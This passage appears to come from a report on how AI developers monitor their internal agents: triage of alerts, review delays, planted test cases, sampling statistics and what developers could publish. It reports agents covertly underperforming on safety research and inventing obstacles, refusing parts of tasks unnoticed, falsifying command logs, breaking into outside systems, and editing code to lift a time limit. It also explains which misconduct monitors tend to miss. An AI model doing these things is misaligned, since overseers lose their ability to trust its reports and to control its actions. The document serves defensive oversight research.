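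As in the Target breach, people had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant as a whole, so a better detector would not have been enough. Each group saw something that had an ordinary explanation or an easy fix. The 27 June decision is also easier to criticise in hindsight, since a model behaving oddly in a hacking test may not have seemed alarming at the time.

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring system had been running on these evaluations, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of exactly this behaviour. A page would also have helped only if it had received a better response than the June alert did.

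OpenAI now expects people who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have continued only if somebody had shown that it was safe. The rule will interrupt more harmless work, which is a reasonable tradeoff if severe alerts are rare and missing a real one does great harm. OpenAI eventually wants the most serious alerts to shut activity down automatically.

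The case of the agent that reached an outside chatbot shows how much time such a rule could save. The two and a half hours between the start of the review and the end of the run made up almost 90% of the total delay, so a faster monitor would have made hardly any difference. Anthropic's review is slower because its researchers work through selected cases in batches. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that its researchers almost always read a transcript within a week, and within a few days when a model is new. At that pace, they can learn from a mistake but can seldom stop it.

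Anthropic has also described a review backlog. The company uses automated checks to find training environments that reward cheating, and a person has to decide on each flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, which it reinstated only after repairs. The flags concerned training tasks rather than agents' actions, but this is the clearest public example of an AI developer whose reviewers could not keep up. Anthropic dealt with the backlog by halting the work that produced the flags. Halting agents that its whole staff relies on would be much harder.

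### Harm that looks like ordinary failure

Some misconduct leaves little for a monitor to flag. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks that OpenAI presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as work to make models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior.

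Even when the model was apparently trying, it failed on 84% of the items, so a failed safety task looked like any other failed task. The difference shows up only across many items. Reliably detecting a gap between success rates of 10% and 16% would take roughly 490 items of each kind, assuming the items are independent. A monitor that judges one transcript at a time can't make that comparison, and neither can a person who reads 50 selected transcripts a week. Either could still notice an invented obstacle, but only with enough knowledge of the task to see that the obstacle wasn't real.

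In April, Anthropic judged that its monitors would catch most kinds of misconduct by coding agents, but not strategic underperformance. People can overlook missing work even when an agent has refused to do it. According to a story on the trading site Webull, Anthropic's August report describes a case in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and their operators did not notice until a manual review three days later.

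## Ways to measure and reduce what the filters miss

A reviewer who reads every alert in the queue still learns nothing about the cases that never entered it. In the running example, the monitor misses ten of the week's 100 harmful sessions and the triage filter drops another 18, so nobody reads the transcripts of those 28. To estimate how many cases are missed, a developer can read a random sample of the unopened transcripts, plant harmful cases and track what happens to them, or compare its findings with reports that don't depend on the monitor.

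### Reading a random sample

Suppose a share p of the unflagged sessions is harmful. The chance that n random readings include no harmful session is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n ≈ 3 / p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse: a team that reads n random sessions and finds no harm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

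For an event that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, n is about 300,000. The unflagged sessions in the example have close to that rate, with ten harmful ones among 989,911. Reading 300,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take 25 people a year. If the readers recognised only 80% of the harmful sessions they opened, they would need to read 375,000. Finding one harmful session would still leave the rate uncertain, anywhere between one in 54,000 and one in 12 million.

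Finding a missed harmful session takes much less reading among the flags that the filter dropped than in unflagged traffic. About 9,500 dropped flags include 18 harmful sessions, or one in 530, so reading about 1,600 of them gives a 95% chance of opening at least one. One person could do that in seven weeks. A developer that audits only unflagged traffic would be searching where missed harmful sessions are harder to find and, in this example, fewer in number.

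A team can also sample more heavily just below the monitor's threshold. In the earlier table, loosening the threshold from a 1% to a 3.6% false-alarm rate caught about six more harmful sessions and added 25,600 false flags. So more than half of the monitor's ten misses lie in that narrow band, and reading about 13,000 of its sessions at random would probably find at least one. Because the sampling is uneven, the team has to estimate the total by counting each harmful session it finds as one divided by its chance of selection. If it reads half of the sessions in the band and one in 1,000 of the rest, a harmful session from the band counts as two and one from elsewhere counts as 1,000.

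This works well for borderline cases but badly for concealed ones. An agent that successfully hides its actions gets a score far below the threshold, where the team reads almost nothing. When the team does find such a case, it alone adds 1,000 to the estimate. Having another AI model read the sample would reduce the team's reading, but models tend to miss the same cases, so the estimate would probably be too low.

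### Planting known cases

In a seeded test, the developer puts a known harmful case into the normal stream and checks whether anyone catches it. Each planted case tests the chain of filters and reviewers directly, so the developer needs to check far fewer cases than it would by sampling the normal stream. If reviewers caught all 300 planted cases, the developer could be 95% confident that the miss rate for cases like those was below 1%.

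Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for years. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Managers check each screener's results monthly, and anyone below the target detection rate must take remedial training. The TSA also runs about 6,500 covert tests a year, in which people try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Screeners who fail one must retrain before they return to screening. Complete records also matter, and GAO (2016) recommended that the TSA make airports submit all their projected-image results to a national database. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented.

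The projected images also keep screeners attentive, since real weapons are so rare. Planted cases might similarly weaken the low-prevalence effect in a queue of AI flags. If they did, the measured detection rate would apply only while the planting continued.

For AI agents, the planted case should enter as agent activity, before the monitor reads it, so that the developer can see which stage misses it. Placing cases directly in the reviewers' queue is faster but tests only the reviewers. A team that reads 50 cases a week could accept five planted ones, which would take a tenth of its time and produce 100 results in 20 weeks. If it caught 80 of the 100, the true catch rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%, a much narrower range than Anthropic's test with five planted transcripts could give. Someone other than the reviewers also has to make sure that a planted flaw never runs on a real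 system.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that seeded tests probably overstate detection in ordinary use. They cite evidence that both human reviewers and AI models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. They also point to clinical laboratories, which US rules require to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. A laboratory that recognises a test sample can give it extra care.

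Planted cases may also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note that projected images sometimes contain visual artefacts or implausible scenarios, which could make the method less useful. This problem is serious for AI monitors. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how they produced the test cases.

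A developer can partly check whether its monitor reacts to the artificiality of planted sessions rather than the harm in them by also planting harmless sessions made in the same way. If the monitor flagged those more often than ordinary harmless traffic, it would be responding to something about how the developer made them, and the measured detection rate would be too high. This check wouldn't show whether the planted harm resembles what a real agent would do, which nobody can establish for misconduct that hasn't happened yet.

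### Channels that don't depend on the monitor

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, reveal what breast screening missed. For AI agents, the nearest equivalents are problems found through employees' reports, incident logs and ordinary computer security. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. The alarm responded to network traffic, so a persuasive explanation in the agent's transcript would not have prevented it.

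Two channels are less independent than they look if they use the same records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Agents had also learned to falsify the record of their commands, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. A monitor, a random audit and a human reviewer would all have the same gaps if they read only transcripts. Logs from the network or the file system would help if the agents can't alter them. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record AI systems' actions as security-critical infrastructure.

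Someone also needs to be responsible for handling employees' reports. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents did not name who was responsible for incident reporting, or who had the authority to pause or restrict an agent. Companies may have assigned these roles internally, but outsiders can't check.

With two separate channels, a developer can estimate how many incidents both missed. The method is called capture–recapture, after the way ecologists count fish: they tag one catch, release it and see how many tagged fish turn up in the next. If the first channel finds n₁ incidents, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, then

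estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose that in a year the monitoring pipeline finds 40 harmful incidents and employees report 30, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 100. The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 remain unknown. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from about 65 to 130.

The formula is accurate only if the pipeline is as likely to find an incident that employees reported as one they didn't. This is usually false, because blatant incidents are easier for everyone to notice. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful sessions, the monitor flagged 400 and employees reported 50, all of which the monitor had also flagged. The estimate would be 400 × 50 / 50 = 400, which leaves out the 600 that the monitor missed. The estimate can also be too high, for example when employees mostly notice lost work and the monitor mostly flags security violations,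 so the overlap is small.

A third channel lets the developer test for some of the dependence between channels, but capture–recapture cannot count a kind of harm that no channel detects. It is therefore more useful for accidents such as deleted jobs than for concealed sabotage. The overlap between employee reports and the monitor's alerts is also informative only if employees report incidents without having heard about the alerts. When blatant incidents dominate both lists, the developer should treat the estimate as a minimum.

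### What developers could publish

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is one of two groups that have proposed figures that would let outsiders judge a pipeline. It wants developers to report how much of their agents' output they monitor in each type of deployment. It also asks for the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from an attack to its detection. Finally, it recommends that the planted attacks resemble plausible real ones, since the other figures mean little if they don't.

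Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research, would combine the stages into one miss rate, the share of flaws planted across all agent activity that neither the monitors nor the people catch. They would measure the total time from action to fix by adding the delays from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. They think governments should treat a surge of flags that lengthens this total as a warning that reviewers are overwhelmed. They also want companies to report separately any flags that AI agents resolve without a person.

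GovAI's version is more useful for finding where a chain fails, but the single miss rate is harder to misread. For example, a company could report that its reviewers escalate 95% of the planted cases they see, even though its filter drops half of all planted cases before they reach reviewers. Publishing both measures would take little extra work, because the company can calculate them from the same planted cases.

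The table shows how much the two companies have made public.

| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of internal agent activity monitored | From 100% down to 0.02%, depending on the type of traffic | Over 99.9% of traffic in its coding deployment |
| Share of planted cases that reach people | Four of five surfaced in one test, for one of its monitors | Not published |
| Share of those cases that people recognise | Not published | Not published |
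| Time to response | Review almost always within a week | In one incident, 15 minutes to the flag, three more to review and 2.5 hours to stop the run |

Even the coverage figures have limits, since Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI reports monitoring its models in "most" settings, not all. The third row is the largest gap. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated approval systems by planting failures in real agents' records, so the method is practical, but those tests did not include the people later in the review process.

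A company that reports its own miss rate has an incentive to plant easy test cases. It also has a good reason to publish little, because details of what the monitors miss could help an agent or an attacker avoid them. The TSA, for example, keeps its target score and covert test results secret. Pistillo and colleagues allow for this secrecy by letting companies disclose the figures confidentially to government, with outside assessors checking them, though the public would then have to trust the assessors.

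### What outside assessors can add

An embedded assessor, who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, can test the live pipeline instead of a description of it. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, the tester found that monitoring missed the calls made by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its task. That gap would have been hard to see from outside, and no test of the monitor's accuracy would have exposed it. In October, METR described a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which one METR staff member and one from Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses.

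Assessors can also get information from companies that publish nothing about this kind of monitoring. According to GovAI, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published information about it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google and Meta also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

These exercises are expensive and have tended to cover only the early steps in the chain. METR's account of its work at Anthropic does not mention any test of how flags reached people or what people did with them. The investigation at OpenAI grew from two planned days on site to six and covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, at a cost of about $400,000. They also could not question the model involved.

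*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends assessing monitoring systems continuously, because they change too quickly for occasional visits, and publishing a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive details, but the assessors would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment so far, which examined how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

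An assessor could help most with triage by planting the fake cases itself. The company would not know which cases were fake or be able to choose easy ones, and the assessor could follow each planted case to the reviewer's decision.

### Remedies and what they cost

Most of the evidence for particular remedies comes from arithmetic or from other fields.

The strongest case is for limiting what agents may do. An agent without permission to delete other people's jobs can't delete them by mistake or trigger false alarms about doing so. Well-chosen limits can also reduce the harmless requests sent to a reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for its automated approval system, advises users whose reviewer gets too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox first. For example, they might let the agent write to one scratch folder or run the exact command that tests a project.

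A looser boundary also reduces the number of alerts, but it does so by letting more actions go unreviewed. OpenAI warns that broad rules often erase the boundary the reviewer is meant to enforce. Developers should therefore judge a new rule by what it permits, not by how many alerts it prevents.

A limit also has to be one the agent can't change. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh) describes a research agent built by Sakana AI that hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to extend the limit by editing the code. Strict limits take engineering time to set up and make agents less useful for open-ended work, which may be why Anthropic runs only some of its internal agents in sandboxes.

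Ranking flags instead of discarding them requires little beyond extra storage. It works best when reviewers get a fixed number of cases each week, few enough to read carefully. In Turan's simulation, extra escalations wore out the simulated reviewer, which supports setting a limit but can't show what it should be.

Part of that budget should go to random checks. In the running example, reviewers who read the 50 highest-ranked flags catch about 25 harmful sessions a week. If they instead read the top 40 and ten random flags from the rest, they catch about 22. They would need about 48 weeks of these checks for a 95% chance of opening even one harmful session that the ranking had placed too low. For a team this small, planted cases are a better way to test the ranking, because random checks reveal so little each week and cause reviewers to miss about three more harmful sessions. A few random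 checks are still worthwhile because they can turn up a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant. A fixed budget also leaves more real cases unread when flags surge.

There is good reason to show reviewers the raw evidence beside the AI summary, but little direct evidence that doing so works. Passi and Singh recommend making it easy to connect an agent's output to the work behind it. In the biology laboratory they studied, agents appeared to complete tasks, but closer review found that some results came from shortcuts or misaligned data. More evidence can help a lot, at least for AI monitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites METR tests in which access to an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. OpenAI's automated reviewer does not get the agent's reasoning.

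Human reviewers have less time than monitors, and Passi and Singh warn that complex records can overwhelm people. Reviewers could follow links from the summary to the underlying commands in seconds, but this would only help them catch false statements. To catch an omission, they would also need information the summariser didn't select, such as a complete list of the files the agent deleted and the passwords it used.

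Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's verdict should be less influenced by it. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The trial doesn't show how many more harmful sessions reviewers would catch by judging first.

Judging each session before reading its summary could slow reviewers so much that they catch fewer harmful sessions. Suppose that reading without a summary takes twice as long, so the team gets through 25 flags a week instead of 50. The top 25 contain about 20 harmful sessions and the top 50 contain about 31. Even if the reviewers recognised all 20, they would catch fewer than the 25 they catch now. Judging first would catch more only if the summaries had lowered the share of harmful sessions that reviewers recognise to below about 65%.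 A developer could try it on a random tenth of cases, which would slow the team only a little and would also measure how much the summaries sway reviewers.

Rotating reviewers between teams has the weakest support. Mitchell and colleagues propose it, along with training reviewers to notice their own fatigue, but tested neither. Some radiologists and image labellers became less accurate over the course of a day or session, so shorter shifts may help. But reviewers who move between teams lose the kind of familiarity that lets a nurse know which patient's alarm can wait, and the company has to train more people. Passi and Singh add that reviewers need expertise in the work they oversee and the authority to intervene, which makes them harder to replace. Before hiring anyone, a developer could plant test cases at the start and end of existing shifts and check whether reviewers miss more of the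 later ones.
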